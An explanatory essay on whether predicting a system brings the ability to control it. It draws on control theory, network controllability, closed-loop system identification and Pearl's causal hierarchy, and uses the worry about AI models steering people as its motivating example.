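# Does predicting a system imply being able to control it?

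## What does it mean to predict a system, and what does it mean to control it?

Predicting a system means saying what it will do, and controlling it means making it do what one has chosen. Engineers who build aircraft or chemical plants usually want to do both and often use the same equations for each, which may be why so many people assume that good enough prediction brings control. Whether it does is a question for control theory (the mathematics of driving a system to a desired state), as well as for statistics, computer science and the study of how people react to forecasts about themselves. The question has become more practical now that AI systems can model human behaviour.

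Prediction and control can each exist without the other. Astronomers can predict the time of a solar eclipse to the second, years ahead, but nobody can delay it. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees through a winter night without forecasting anything. It only switches the heater on when the room is colder than 20 degrees and off when it is warmer.

### The terms

The heated room illustrates the usual terms. The *state* of a system is the set of facts about it now that, together with its future inputs, determine what it does next, or at least the odds. For the room, this is roughly the air temperature. An *input* is anything a controller can set that affects the system, here the heater switch. An *output* is something one can measure, here the thermometer reading. The weather also affects the room, but nobody can set it, so it is not an input in this sense.

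A *model* is a rule for working out what the system does from its state and its inputs. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside, the room loses one hundredth of the difference between indoors and outdoors each minute, and a running heater adds 0.3 degrees a minute. Write T for the temperature now, and let u be 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. One minute later the temperature will be

T + 0.01 × (5 − T) + 0.3 × u

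If the temperature starts at 20 degrees and a timer will keep the heater off for the next hour, the formula gives about 13 degrees at the end of that hour. This is a *passive forecast*, a statement of what a system will do if the forecaster does nothing to it. A table of eclipses contains only passive forecasts. The formula can also give an *interventional prediction*, a statement of what a system would do if someone deliberately applied a given input. If someone switched the heater on and left it on for the hour, the formula gives about 27 degrees. Both numbers may be accurate, but someone who had only the first would not know how the switch affects the temperature.

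The "would" in that definition can seem unclear, especially if the system includes the person or machine doing the choosing. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, offers a way to make it precise in his *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988). Suppose several finite automata (simple machines with a fixed number of internal states) are wired together. Automaton 1 *can* put automaton 3 in state 7 by time 10 if some sequence of signals on automaton 1's output lines would have that effect, even if automaton 1 will in fact send other signals. This definition treats automaton 1's output signals as open to choice, as if the wires carrying them had been cut. McCarthy gives the example of a robot that has to paint a ceiling and a stepladder. If it reasoned that, as a deterministic device, it could do only what it was fated to do, it would never compare the two orders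 in which it could paint them. He wants it to conclude that it can paint either one first, and then to start with the ceiling so that it doesn't get paint on its feet.

In *Elbow Room* (1984), Daniel Dennett says that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A driver controls a car despite being unable to make it fly, because flying isn't one of a car's normal states. Someone who can only shove the car down a hill affects it without controlling it, because they can't choose among its normal states. Dennett's *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019) says that causation and control "are not the same thing", using remote control and ballistic trajectories as examples. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight but can't change where it lands after letting go, whereas the pilot of a radio-controlled plane can still change its course in flight.

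Someone who wants to win the lottery and does win has not controlled the outcome, because the win was luck. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd, in *The contours of control*, measures an agent's control by how often it would get close enough to what it intends across a large and well-chosen set of possible circumstances. Control then comes in degrees, and a single success is little evidence of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) also makes reliability part of its definition, and adds that the goal must not be "a foregone conclusion". In its example, anyone who adopts the goal that the sun should rise tomorrow will achieve it without fail, but humanity does not control the sun. Nor does an astronomer control next year's eclipse by wanting it to happen on schedule.

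*Control* is the ability to bring a system reliably to a chosen outcome using the available inputs. Strictly speaking, the person who turned the dial to 20 controls the room's temperature, and the thermostat is the means. Chin and colleagues similarly distinguish the "entity" that sets a goal from the "system" it uses to reach it, while allowing that the two can overlap or coincide.

The thermostat uses *feedback*, which means it adjusts the heating in response to the room's temperature. Engineers call this a closed loop. A heater on a timer runs in open loop, with its inputs fixed in advance, so it keeps heating even if the evening is unexpectedly warm. A thermostat doesn't need the formula above because it keeps measuring the temperature.

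Hardly anyone controls people in the full sense, so a weaker word is useful. *Steering* is shifting a system's behaviour towards a chosen outcome, even if only partly, and control is steering that reliably succeeds. An advertiser who raises sales by two per cent has steered shoppers, though most of them bought what they would have bought anyway. Some social theorists who follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann hold that outsiders can never command a social system, only "perturb" it. Chin and colleagues reply that the alternatives these theorists recommend, such as watching how a system operates and shaping its conditions, are structurally very close to what Chin and colleagues mean by control. The two sides seem to disagree largely about how much success the word "control" requires.

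### Why people link the two

The pairing of prediction and control in psychology is more than a century old. John B. Watson's *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913) founded behaviourism, the school that studies what organisms do and leaves their consciousness aside. Watson wrote that the theoretical goal of psychology "is the prediction and control of behavior". He thought a complete psychology would let one work out the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response. The second inference is close to what a controller does, since a controller starts with a desired response and has to find something that produces it. Watson's "final reason" for studying how organisms adjust was to learn methods by which he might control behaviour.

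B. F. Skinner, the most influential behaviourist of the next generation, called the manifesto's opening lines "carefully written sentences" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*). In *Science and Human Behavior*, first published in 1953, Skinner (2014) took up the same two aims and connected them fairly carefully. He wrote that predicting an event lets us prepare for it, but that if we can arrange conditions in the ways the laws of a science specify, "we not only predict, we control". He also held that discovering the causes of behaviour lets us predict it, and that we can control it to the extent that we can manipulate those causes. So even in Skinner's version, control requires the ability to manipulate causes as well as knowledge of them. He thought that teachers, employers, governments and advertisers already had this ability, and that a science of behaviour would help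 them use it better. By 1971 he was arguing in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* that such a science should replace the traditional picture of autonomous man. Noam Chomsky attacked the claim that year in a review on chomsky.info (1971), which presents Skinner as telling people not to object when a behavioural technology "improves the system of control".

Work unrelated to behaviourism also links prediction to control. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) divides the study of complex systems, such as economies, ecosystems and road networks, into explanation, prediction and intervention, and describes prediction as the bridge from explanation to intervention. One of its examples is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows traffic across a whole network. Planners who understand why this happens can identify the roads responsible and close them, which lets more cars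 through without building anything.

Xu and colleagues argue that interventions will probably fail if they rest on a theory that predicts badly, which makes good prediction close to a requirement for intervening. Similarly, the physicist David Wolpert proves in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that control implies a weak form of inference, so a device that controls a quantity can also, in a limited sense, infer it. Neither claim implies that being able to predict a system is enough to control it.

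Still, it is easy to see why people fear that prediction brings control. In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, a mathematical science of society called psychohistory lets a small group foresee the course of history and nudge it. If such a science existed, whoever owned it might direct everyone else. Dennett thinks a related fear has led many people to want to be absolutely unpredictable. He thinks free will requires less than that, and that people need only enough privacy of thought to keep others from turning them into puppets. Today the worry extends to AI. A model trained on enough records of what people say and choose might predict them well, and the model or the company that runs it could then direct them.

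### The argument and its five conditions

Stripped down, the worry is a one-step argument. An AI system predicts people closely; therefore it can steer them.

A model's predictive accuracy does not, on its own, guarantee that any part of an obvious method for controlling a system with it will work. Suppose a magazine wants a subscriber to renew, and has a model that predicts renewals with 95 per cent accuracy. The magazine lists the messages it could send, uses the model to predict how the subscriber would respond to each, sends the one with the best predicted response, and follows up if the first attempt falls short. For this method to work, five further things have to be true.

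To control whether a subscriber renews, the magazine must have *reach*, meaning that something it can do must be capable of bringing about the renewal. If the subscriber has lost her job and is cancelling everything, the model may predict the cancellation perfectly, but there may be no message that prevents it. The heated room has the same kind of limit. When it is 5 degrees outside, the heater can never take the room above 35, however anyone works the switch. Watson met this limit on the Tortugas islands, where he studied wild birds and tried to produce their responses at will. He had little success because he couldn't control food, water, light, temperature or the birds' social relations, though he did influence the birds "in a measure" by moving the nest and the egg. Skinner stated the general rule that we gain control over behaviour "only insofar as we can control the factors responsible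 for it". For many engineered systems, control theory provides an exact test of reach.

The model must also be right about what effect the messages would have, which is *causal knowledge*. Suppose the model got its 95 per cent largely from the fact that subscribers who open the monthly newsletter tend to renew. If they open it because they already like the magazine, a catchier subject line will get more newsletters opened without changing renewals. The passive forecasts were accurate, but the magazine mistook them for interventional predictions.

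The next condition is *search*, which means finding the right message. Someone could have a model that correctly predicts the response to every possible message and still not know which message produces the response they want. There are 10 to the power of 60 ways to string together twenty words from a vocabulary of a thousand. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to try one at a time. Similarly, the owner of a combination lock may know exactly how it behaves (it opens for one code and stays shut for the rest) and still be locked out for a long time after forgetting the code.

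*Correction* requires either that errors be small enough not to matter or that the magazine be able to notice them and adjust along the way. If a plan has ten steps and each independently works 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan works only about 60 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues describe two ways errors can be a bigger problem. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible. In a system with many interacting parts, one may know the overall statistical relation between stimulus and response but not how strongly the system will respond to a particular stimulus. A thermostat can correct its errors because it measures the temperature again a moment later, but someone who can send only one message has no chance to adjust.

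The last condition, *no undoing*, is that the people the model describes must not cancel the effect. Subscribers may work out that discounts go to those who hesitate, and start hesitating on purpose. Skinner considered a simple version, in which we tell a friend that he is going to buy a certain kind of car and he reacts by buying a different kind. Skinner answered that we don't have to tell the friend the prediction. That works better in a laboratory than for a published opinion poll, and it doesn't address what happens when people never see the forecast but react to the intervention itself.

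How much these conditions add depends on what "predicts closely" means in the premise. If it covers only passive forecasts, all five are extra assumptions. A defender of the argument could mean, more strongly, that the system correctly predicts what people would do in response to every input anyone might try, including their later attempts to resist. The premise would then include causal knowledge and rule out prediction errors. The magazine would still need a message that works and some way to find it, and it might foresee that subscribers will resist without being able to stop them.

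The conclusion can also vary in strength. To control the subscriber in Dennett's sense, the magazine would have to be able to reliably get whichever response it wanted. Steering is a much weaker requirement. The magazine would only have to find a message that made the response it wanted slightly more likely, even if a better message existed. That might be enough for a company with ten million subscribers, even if it could not tell which of them it had swayed.

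## Can a system be fully predictable and still impossible to steer?

A system can be fully predictable and still impossible to steer. Eclipses are an extreme example, because nobody can influence them. Most systems that people want to steer do respond to some input, and how far people can control them depends on which parts the available inputs can move. Control theory gives an exact answer for *linear* systems, in which effects are proportional to their causes and add up.

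A linear system develops step by step according to two equations:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

y(k) = Cx(k)

The state x(k) is a list of n numbers that describe the system at step k, u(k) contains the inputs at that step, and y(k) contains the outputs. The matrices A, B and C are tables of fixed numbers. A determines how the state changes by itself, B determines how the inputs change it, and C determines what the instruments measure. The heated room is an example with n = 1. If x is how many degrees warmer the room is than the air outside, A is 0.99 and B is 0.3.

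Anyone who knows the matrices, the current state and the future inputs can calculate every later state, so all such systems are fully predictable in principle. But they differ greatly in how far anyone can steer them.

### Kalman's tests

In the early 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman found a simple test of reach. Suppose the system starts with every number in its state at zero. After one step the state is Bu(0). After two steps it is ABu(0) + Bu(1), and after three it is A²Bu(0) + ABu(1) + Bu(2). Whatever the inputs are, they can only produce mixtures of the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on. This series never gains a new direction after its first n terms, as Liu and Barabási (2015) explain in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, so one only has to examine the matrix

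[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

The *rank* of this matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. If the rank is n, some sequence of inputs can take the system from any state to any other, and the system is *controllable*. If the rank is lower, the inputs can move the state in only that many independent directions. A nonzero starting state shifts the result by a known amount but adds no new directions.

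Kalman's other test checks whether a system's state can be worked out from its outputs. With no inputs, the successive outputs are Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on. If the matrix that stacks C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ on top of one another has rank n, these outputs determine the starting state, and the system is *observable*. This also holds with known inputs, because their effects can be subtracted. Observability matters to a forecaster, who needs today's state to calculate tomorrow's. Forecasting only the outputs doesn't require it, because the unobservable part of a linear system never affects them.

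The two tests are *duals*. Transposing A and B (turning their rows into columns) turns the controllability matrix into an observability matrix of the same rank. So A and B pass the first test exactly when their transposes pass the second, which is how Reynolds states the duality in *Coarse graining and control theory model reduction*. This doesn't prove that prediction and control go together, because the duality links two different systems. In the second system, every influence runs the opposite way, and sensors sit where the first has inputs. The two are the same system only if all influences are symmetrical and the sensors sit exactly where the inputs enter. Otherwise a system can easily pass one test and fail the other.

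### One broadcast, two people

Suppose two people have opinions about a planned tram line, on a scale where positive numbers are support, negative numbers are opposition and zero is indifference. Each week both opinions shrink to 0.9 times their previous value, and then both people see a broadcast that adds u to each opinion. In matrix form, A is 0.9 times the identity matrix, so neither person influences the other, and B is the column (1, 1). AB is (0.9, 0.9), a multiple of B, so the matrix [B, AB] has rank 1. Controllability requires rank 2, so the system is not controllable.

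It is easy to see what has gone wrong by following the sum of the two opinions and the gap between them:

new sum = 0.9 × old sum + 2u

new gap = 0.9 × old gap

The broadcaster can steer the sum but not the gap, because u does not appear in the second equation. If the two people start at 3 and −1, the gap is 4, and ten weeks later it will be about 1.4 whatever anyone broadcasts.

The gap is also the easiest thing here to forecast, partly because no input affects it. You can forecast it from its present value alone, whereas forecasting one person's opinion requires knowing the coming broadcasts.

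If a survey measures both opinions separately, this system is observable but not controllable. Sending each person a separate message would make it controllable, because B would become the identity matrix, the rank would rise to 2, and the sender could set the gap as well as the sum. If the sender has separate messages but the only survey reports the sum, the system is controllable but not observable. The sender could then move the gap anywhere, but couldn't work out from the survey where it started.

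Kalman also showed that a suitable change of coordinates splits any linear system into four parts. Suppose a council can write separate letters to Ana and Ben but not to Carla and Dev. It surveys Ana and Carla but not Ben and Dev, and none of the four influences the others. Ana's opinion is both controllable and observable, Ben's is only controllable, Carla's is only observable, and Dev's is neither. In most systems, the four parts are combinations of people's opinions, like the sum and the gap, rather than the opinions of individual people. Only the part that Ana represents affects how the outputs respond to the inputs, and Reynolds notes that a system may contain any number of other internal states that don't. The council might predict Carla's survey answers perfectly for years and still be unable to change them.

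### What it costs to reach a state

The single broadcast fails because both people forget at the same rate. If the second person's opinion fades to 0.5 of its strength each week instead of 0.9, AB becomes (0.9, 0.5) and the rank is 2. Suppose both people start at 0, and the broadcaster wants the first to end at 1 and the second at 0. A broadcast of 2.5 puts both at 2.5. By the next week their opinions have faded to 2.25 and 1.25, because the first person forgets more slowly, and a broadcast of −1.25 then leaves them at 1 and 0.

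Steering gets harder as the two memories become more alike. If the second person's rate is 0.89, the same result requires broadcasts of 100 and −89. The rank is still 2, because it counts independent directions without measuring how close they are to each other.

The size of the inputs needed can also depend heavily on the direction in which the system is moved. For example, let the fading rates again be 0.9 and 0.5, so that A = diag(0.9, 0.5), and let the first person hardly listen, so that B = (0.01, 1). The rank is 2, so the system is controllable. Moving it from (0, 0) to (0, 1) in two steps takes inputs of −2.5 and 2.25, but moving it from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in two steps takes inputs of 250 and −125. In the second case, the second person's opinion rises to 250 after the first step and returns to zero after the second.

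Engineers measure this cost with the *controllability Gramian*, which for a plan of K steps is

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + … + (Aᴷ⁻¹B)(Aᴷ⁻¹B)ᵀ

where the raised T marks a matrix with its rows turned into columns. The smallest possible sum of squared inputs that takes the system from zero to a target v is vᵀW⁻¹v. The usual name for this sum is *control energy*, though it need not be energy in the physical sense. In the example it is about 11 for the target (0, 1) and 78,125 for the target (1, 0). Directions in which W is tiny are expensive, and if W is zero in some direction, no input reaches it at all.

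If the sender can take as many steps as they like, the energy needed to reach (1, 0) falls from 78,125 to about 3,600, but no further. Liu and Barabási describe the same pattern in general, with a longer deadline reducing the energy needed, down to a minimum set by the system's tendency to return to rest.

Most real inputs have limits, but Kalman's test assumes they can be any size. If no message in the example can be stronger than 1, the first person's opinion can never rise from zero to more than 0.1, however long the campaign lasts, so the target (1, 0) is out of reach. The heated room also passes the test, despite its maximum temperature of 35 degrees, because the test allows unlimited heating and even a heater that runs backwards and cools the room.

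### How many nodes must one control?

Nobody knows all the numbers in A for a network of thousands of genes or people. In 1974 the control theorist C.-T. Lin introduced *structural controllability*, which depends only on the network's wiring, meaning which entries of A and B are zero. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of values for the other entries passes Kalman's test. If one choice passes, almost all do, except in special cases where the values cancel exactly.

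Liu and Barabási describe the two ways a network can fail to be controllable. It may contain a *node* (one of the connected things, such as a gene or a person) that no input can reach through any chain of links. Or it may contain a group of nodes that is influenced only by a smaller group. For example, if two employees listen only to the same boss, someone who controls only the boss can't steer the two employees independently.

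In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási asked how many separate signals it would take to control various real networks. They proved that the answer can be found from a *maximum matching*, the largest set of links in which no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Every node that no link in this set points to needs its own signal, and they call these nodes *driver nodes*. This method avoids trying every combination of nodes, which is infeasible for a large network.

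Gene regulatory networks in yeast and in the bacterium *E. coli* needed separate signals for 75 to 97 per cent of their nodes. Some social networks needed far fewer drivers. A network of 77 people in a manufacturing company needed one, and a network of 46 people in a consulting firm needed two, though a network built from votes on Wikipedia needed drivers for 67 per cent of its members. Liu and colleagues had reason to expect nearly the opposite, that gene networks would need few drivers because they control the cell, and that social networks would need many. The drivers tended not to be the best-connected nodes. When the researchers shuffled the links at random but kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links, the number of drivers hardly changed.

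In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected to the model behind findings such as one driver being enough to control 77 people. That finding may make it look as though a manipulator needs to capture only one of them. The model assumes that a node left alone never changes, unless the data explicitly include a link from the node to itself. Most real nodes do change, as when molecules break down, neurons return to their resting activity or animals die. Once every node has its own rate of decay, a single signal is enough to control practically any network, whatever its wiring.

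Their proof uses the trick from the tram example. They connect one signal to every node, set all the links between nodes to zero and give the nodes different decay rates. The single signal can then separate the nodes, and by Lin's theorem almost every network with the same self-dynamics is controllable too. They call this conclusion "neither reasonable nor practical for real-world networks". They object that a method that can give such an answer addresses the wrong question. They would rather know whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable, like the two people with rates of 0.9 and 0.89.

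Liu and Barabási show from the rank formula that if all the nodes decay at exactly the same rate, the number of drivers is the same as with no decay. They also report that if the changing quantities are on the links instead of the nodes, well-connected nodes become the preferred drivers, so the wiring diagram alone doesn't determine which nodes have to be controlled.

Having one driver also doesn't necessarily mean that controlling one person is enough. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes the drivers from the nodes that receive a signal. If every node has a link to itself, the matching method gives a single driver, but its signal goes to every node, which in a company of 77 would mean all 77 people.

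A controller who can bring a network to a chosen state may not be able to keep it there. Cowan and colleagues point out that holding several quantities at chosen values takes at least as many inputs as quantities. In the tram example with rates of 0.9 and 0.5 and two equally attentive people, one broadcast could bring them to 1 and 0. Holding the first person at 1 takes a further broadcast of 0.1 every week, which gradually raises the second to 0.2.

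The energy that control requires is probably the more serious objection. In the linear models that Liu and Barabási review, the energy needed to move the system in the hardest direction grows exponentially with the size of the network if there is one driver. Adding drivers reduces it steeply. *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks* (Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues, 2015) reports that control takes a feasible amount of energy if every node has its own signal. The review also describes simulations in which numerical attempts to steer a network always failed below a certain number of inputs, even though the network was controllable in theory. The Gramian in those cases is so ill-conditioned that small numerical errors ruin the plan.

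### The dispute about brains

Neuroscientists have argued over how these points apply to the brain. Diffusion imaging traces the bundles of nerve fibres that connect brain regions, producing a wiring diagram with perhaps one or two hundred nodes. In *Controllability of Brain Networks* (2014), Shi Gu and colleagues applied linear control theory to such diagrams. According to Tu, Rocha and colleagues in *Warnings and Caveats in Brain Controllability* (2017), Gu's team concluded that a single region could in theory control the whole brain. The team also concluded that densely connected regions help the brain move into many easily reached states, while weakly connected regions help it move into states that are difficult to reach.

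Tu and colleagues doubted the theoretical claim, which requires the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian to be greater than zero. This eigenvalue measures how far a given amount of energy can move the system in the direction where it is hardest to move. Gu's team had reported an average of 2.5 × 10⁻²³ with a standard deviation of 4.8 × 10⁻²³, which is not clearly different from zero. Even if the average is accurate, it implies a control energy of around 10²³. When Tu and colleagues analysed four sets of brain data, one region was never enough for control, which required between 16 and 28 per cent of the regions. They also scrambled the brain networks at random and found the same relation between a region's connections and its controllability scores, which suggests the scores may reveal little about how brains specifically are organised.

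Fabio Pasqualetti and colleagues replied that numerical checks of controllability are unreliable for problems like this one, and proposed a different method, which showed that one brain network was controllable from a single region. Suweis, Tu and colleagues answered in *Brain Controllability* (2019) that the new method might work, but that nobody had applied it systematically to all regions and datasets. They insisted that for medical uses "only practical controllability matters".

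They also pointed out that a linear model of a brain is at best an approximation that holds for small disturbances. Controlling the brain from one region requires enormous signals, which would push it far outside the range where the model is valid, so the model can't show that such signals would work. Linear models of many other systems have the same problem. In the tram example, no real person's opinion would follow a straight-line rule as far as the swing to 250.

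The critics seem to have the stronger practical argument. A better mathematical method may settle whether a single region could control the model in theory, but even if it could, the 10²³ figure would be no smaller. *Mind Control as a Guide for the Mind* (2016), which is sympathetic to the programme, accepts that one can probably only "guide" a brain rather than control all of it. Guiding a brain would still be steering it, and that might be what a doctor treating epilepsy wants.

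### From matrices to people

Linear models are useful for some questions about people, such as how groups reach agreement. But the results above assume that A and B are known. Nobody has these matrices for a real population, and learning them from data is a separate problem. It would therefore be a mistake to apply numbers such as one driver for 77 employees to real people.

Part of the broadcast argument still holds without linearity. If two people start in the same state, respond to everything in the same way, even nonlinearly, and always receive the same messages, they will always do the same thing, so no broadcast can make one renew a subscription and the other cancel. If they start out different, a broadcast may be able to do more than in the linear model. For example, a speech that delights supporters and enrages opponents widens the gap between them, which is impossible when every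 message adds the same amount to everyone.

A sender who can write to each person separately removes the obstacle in the broadcast example, and is roughly like a controller with a signal for every node. This is one reason to take personalised persuasion more seriously than broadcasting. Writing separately doesn't help with a person who barely responds, like the one with the 0.01. The sender also can't make up for weak influence by sending a message 250 times as strong, because people's attention and patience run out.

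Most persuaders also don't need full controllability, so they can often still steer a system that fails the rank test well enough for their purposes. A company that wants higher total sales can ignore the gap between two customers, and a broadcast that raises the total may be enough. *Clarifying Cognitive Control and the Controllable Connectome* (Medaglia, 2018) makes a similar point about brains. Several different neural states might all lead a person to see a house, so someone who wants to cause that perception only has to produce one of them.

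A nonlinear system that fails a linear test of controllability may still be fully controllable. Liu and Barabási give the example of a car, where the driver has two inputs, the speed and the turning of the steering wheel. In a linear approximation around a car standing still with its wheels straight, neither input changes the car's sideways position or the direction it faces, so the car fails the test. Yet drivers can move a car sideways into a parking space by going forwards and backwards with the wheels turned.

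## Does a model learned by watching show what an intervention would do?

A model learned only by watching a system can forecast it very well and still be wrong about what an intervention would do, even about whether an input raises or lowers the output. For a real system, we have to estimate the matrices A and B from records of its behavior. When those records come only from watching, the estimate of B, which describes the effects of the inputs, is especially likely to be wrong.

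### What the records have to contain

Engineers call this kind of estimation *system identification*. Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification*, defines it as "the art and science of building mathematical models of dynamic systems" from observed inputs and outputs. The engineer chooses a family of candidate models, picks the one that best fits the recorded data (usually with a penalty for complexity), and checks its predictions against new data. Ljung regards this check as the real test, because a flexible enough family will always contain a model that fits the old data.

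Even a model that passes this test may contain nothing reliable about the inputs. Imagine that someone records the heated room on a 5-degree day with the heater running the whole time. From one minute to the next, the temperature follows

new temperature = 0.99 × old temperature + 0.35

The outside air accounts for 0.05 of the 0.35 and the heater for the other 0.3, but the record doesn't show this. A room with a broken heater would warm up in exactly the same way on a 35-degree day. Someone who didn't know the outdoor temperature could keep recording indefinitely without learning whether the heater works, but could find out by switching it off for ten minutes.

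Engineers call an input *persistently exciting* if it varies enough to reveal its effects. *A note on persistency of excitation* (Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues, 2005) defines this property by degree. An input is persistently exciting of order L if no fixed linear rule links the values in every run of L successive values. A heater that is always on reaches only order 1, because each value equals the one before. A heater that switches between on and off every minute reaches only order 2, because each value equals the one two minutes earlier. A heater set by coin flips can reach any order if the record is long enough.

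Willems and colleagues proved the *fundamental lemma* for controllable linear systems without noise. Suppose the system's state has n numbers and the recorded input is persistently exciting of order L + n, a condition on how varied it is. Then every stretch of behaviour of length L that the system can produce is a weighted sum of recorded stretches, so an engineer can calculate how the system would respond to inputs that nobody has tried. In the simplest case, with one input, one output and one number in the state, five measurements can be enough. Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025), in *A New Perspective on Willems’ Fundamental Lemma*, proved the converse, that only persistently exciting inputs are guaranteed to work on every controllable system, though a less varied input may still be enough for a particular one.

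### An operator who always follows the same rule

An input can also vary a great deal and reveal nothing, if it varies only in step with the system. Let y be the number of degrees by which a chemical tank is above its target temperature, and let u be the setting of a valve that heats the tank when u is positive and cools it when u is negative. The tank really behaves like this:

y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + 0.5u(k) + noise

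The operator always sets u = −0.8y, which cools the tank when it is too warm and heats it when it is too cold. Putting this into the formula gives y(k+1) = 0.5y(k) + noise.

An analyst who has complete records of y and u, but doesn't know the two numbers in the formula, will try to fit a model of the form ay + bu. Since u is always −0.8y, the model's prediction is (a − 0.8b)y. The data therefore fix only that a − 0.8b = 0.5, and many pairs of numbers satisfy this:

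| a | b | What the model implies about a heating setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | It warms the tank |
| 0.5 | 0 | It does nothing |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | It cools the tank |

These three models make identical predictions at every step, and they will on new data too as long as the operator keeps to the rule. So neither Ljung's test nor a longer record can separate them. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give the general form of this example and point out that knowing the operator's rule doesn't help either.

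The differences between the models matter when someone uses one to choose an input. If the analyst uses the third model to bring the tank back to its target in one step, it gives u = 0.2y, because 0.1y − 0.5 × 0.2y = 0. In the real tank, this input gives 0.9y + 0.1y = y, so nothing pulls the temperature back towards the target any longer, and the noise accumulates until the temperature has drifted far away. The correct model would have given u = −1.8y.

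Adding a small random signal to the input lets the operator tell the three models apart. If the operator sets u = −0.8y + v, where v is random, the next temperature is 0.5y + 0.5v + noise. The three models predict that v will add 0.5v, nothing and −0.5v, respectively. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and v has a standard deviation of only 0.1, then after 10,000 steps the estimate of b has a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to tell 0.5 from zero.

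Even then, the wrong models forecast almost as well as the true one. Their mean squared error is only 0.25 per cent higher if the model assumes the valve does nothing, and 1 per cent higher if it assumes the valve works backwards. Someone ranking models by forecasting accuracy could easily treat these differences as negligible, even though choosing the wrong model could mean turning the valve the wrong way.

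Changing the rule also identifies a and b. If the operator uses −0.8y for half the time and −0.4y for the other half, the data give two equations, a − 0.8b = 0.5 and a − 0.4b = 0.7, and only the true values of a and b satisfy both. Pelckmans's *System Identification, Lecture 8* (2010) shows that any two different settings are enough for a system of this kind.

Sometimes a single fixed rule is enough too. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975) derived the exact conditions for simple feedback without noise in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*. For example, if the operator reacts one step late, the next temperature is 0.9y(k) − 0.4y(k−1) plus noise, and the effects of the tank and the valve appear separately. But this helps only an analyst who already knows that the earlier temperature has no direct effect on the next one. Gustavsson and colleagues warn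 that nobody can check such knowledge afterwards from the same records.

Controlling a system well can conflict with learning about it. With the ideal rule, u = −1.8y, the next temperature is pure noise, so the records would show no relation between the valve and the next temperature, even though the valve is controlling it. Sobolic and colleagues note that adding a random signal makes the estimates more accurate but disrupts the control. For safety reasons, engineers often can't switch a regulator off, and Gustavsson and colleagues add that in economic and biological systems the feedback may be inherent. In economics, people may also change their behaviour when a policy changes, a difficulty known as the Lucas critique.

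### Seeing and doing

Outside engineering, the usual reason watching misleads is *confounding*, where something influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. In the newsletter example, the confounder is how much the subscriber likes the magazine.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the two kinds of prediction. P(y | x) is the probability of y when one *sees* x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone *sets* x. To calculate the second, one replaces whatever normally determines x with a fixed value and leaves everything else unchanged. This is much like McCarthy's method of treating an automaton's output wires as if someone had cut them.

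Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example of a drug that appears to help in observational data but would lower survival if everyone took it. In an invented population, a quarter of people are naturally resistant to a disease. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have in this population.

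Someone who watched this population would find that 74 per cent of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who didn't. An insurer who learned that a patient was taking the drug would be right to put her chance of survival at 74 per cent. But if officials gave the drug to everyone, only 25 per cent would survive, and if they withheld it from everyone, 40 per cent would. The drug appears to help because most of the people who take it are resistant.

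Pearl's *causal hierarchy* sorts questions into three layers. The first layer is about what one would see, the second is about what would happen if one did something, and the third is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues prove the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which states that complete information about one layer almost never settles all the questions in the layer above. Here "almost never" means that if one drew a system's causal mechanisms at random from any smooth distribution, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

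For any set of mechanisms, there is another set that produces exactly the same observations but a different result under some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also makes this point.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a small example in which a treatment works even though treatment and recovery are uncorrelated in the records. Patients come in four equally common types. Types 1 and 2 get the treatment, and types 3 and 4 don't. Types 1 and 3 recover whether or not they are treated, type 2 never recovers, and type 4 would recover only with the treatment. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover, so the treatment looks useless. But if everyone got it, three quarters would recover.

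Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power would reveal this. That is relevant to AI, where both have greatly improved prediction. But the theorem is about what follows from observations alone, and people usually know something else about the system. Bareinboim and colleagues say the theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible.

### When watching is enough

In the drug example, watching is enough to predict the effect of intervening if the records include blood pressure and the analyst knows that doctors don't use any other sign of resistance to decide whom to treat. The analyst can then compare treated and untreated patients within each blood pressure group. Among people with high blood pressure, who make up about 24 per cent of the population, all treated patients and 70 per cent of untreated patients survive. Among everyone else, the figures are about 2 per cent and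 31 per cent. Weighting the two groups by their share of the population correctly predicts 25 per cent survival if everyone gets the drug and 40 per cent if no one does.

Statisticians call this *adjustment*. It also shows that giving the drug only to people with high blood pressure would let 47 per cent of the population survive, more than if everyone or no one were treated.

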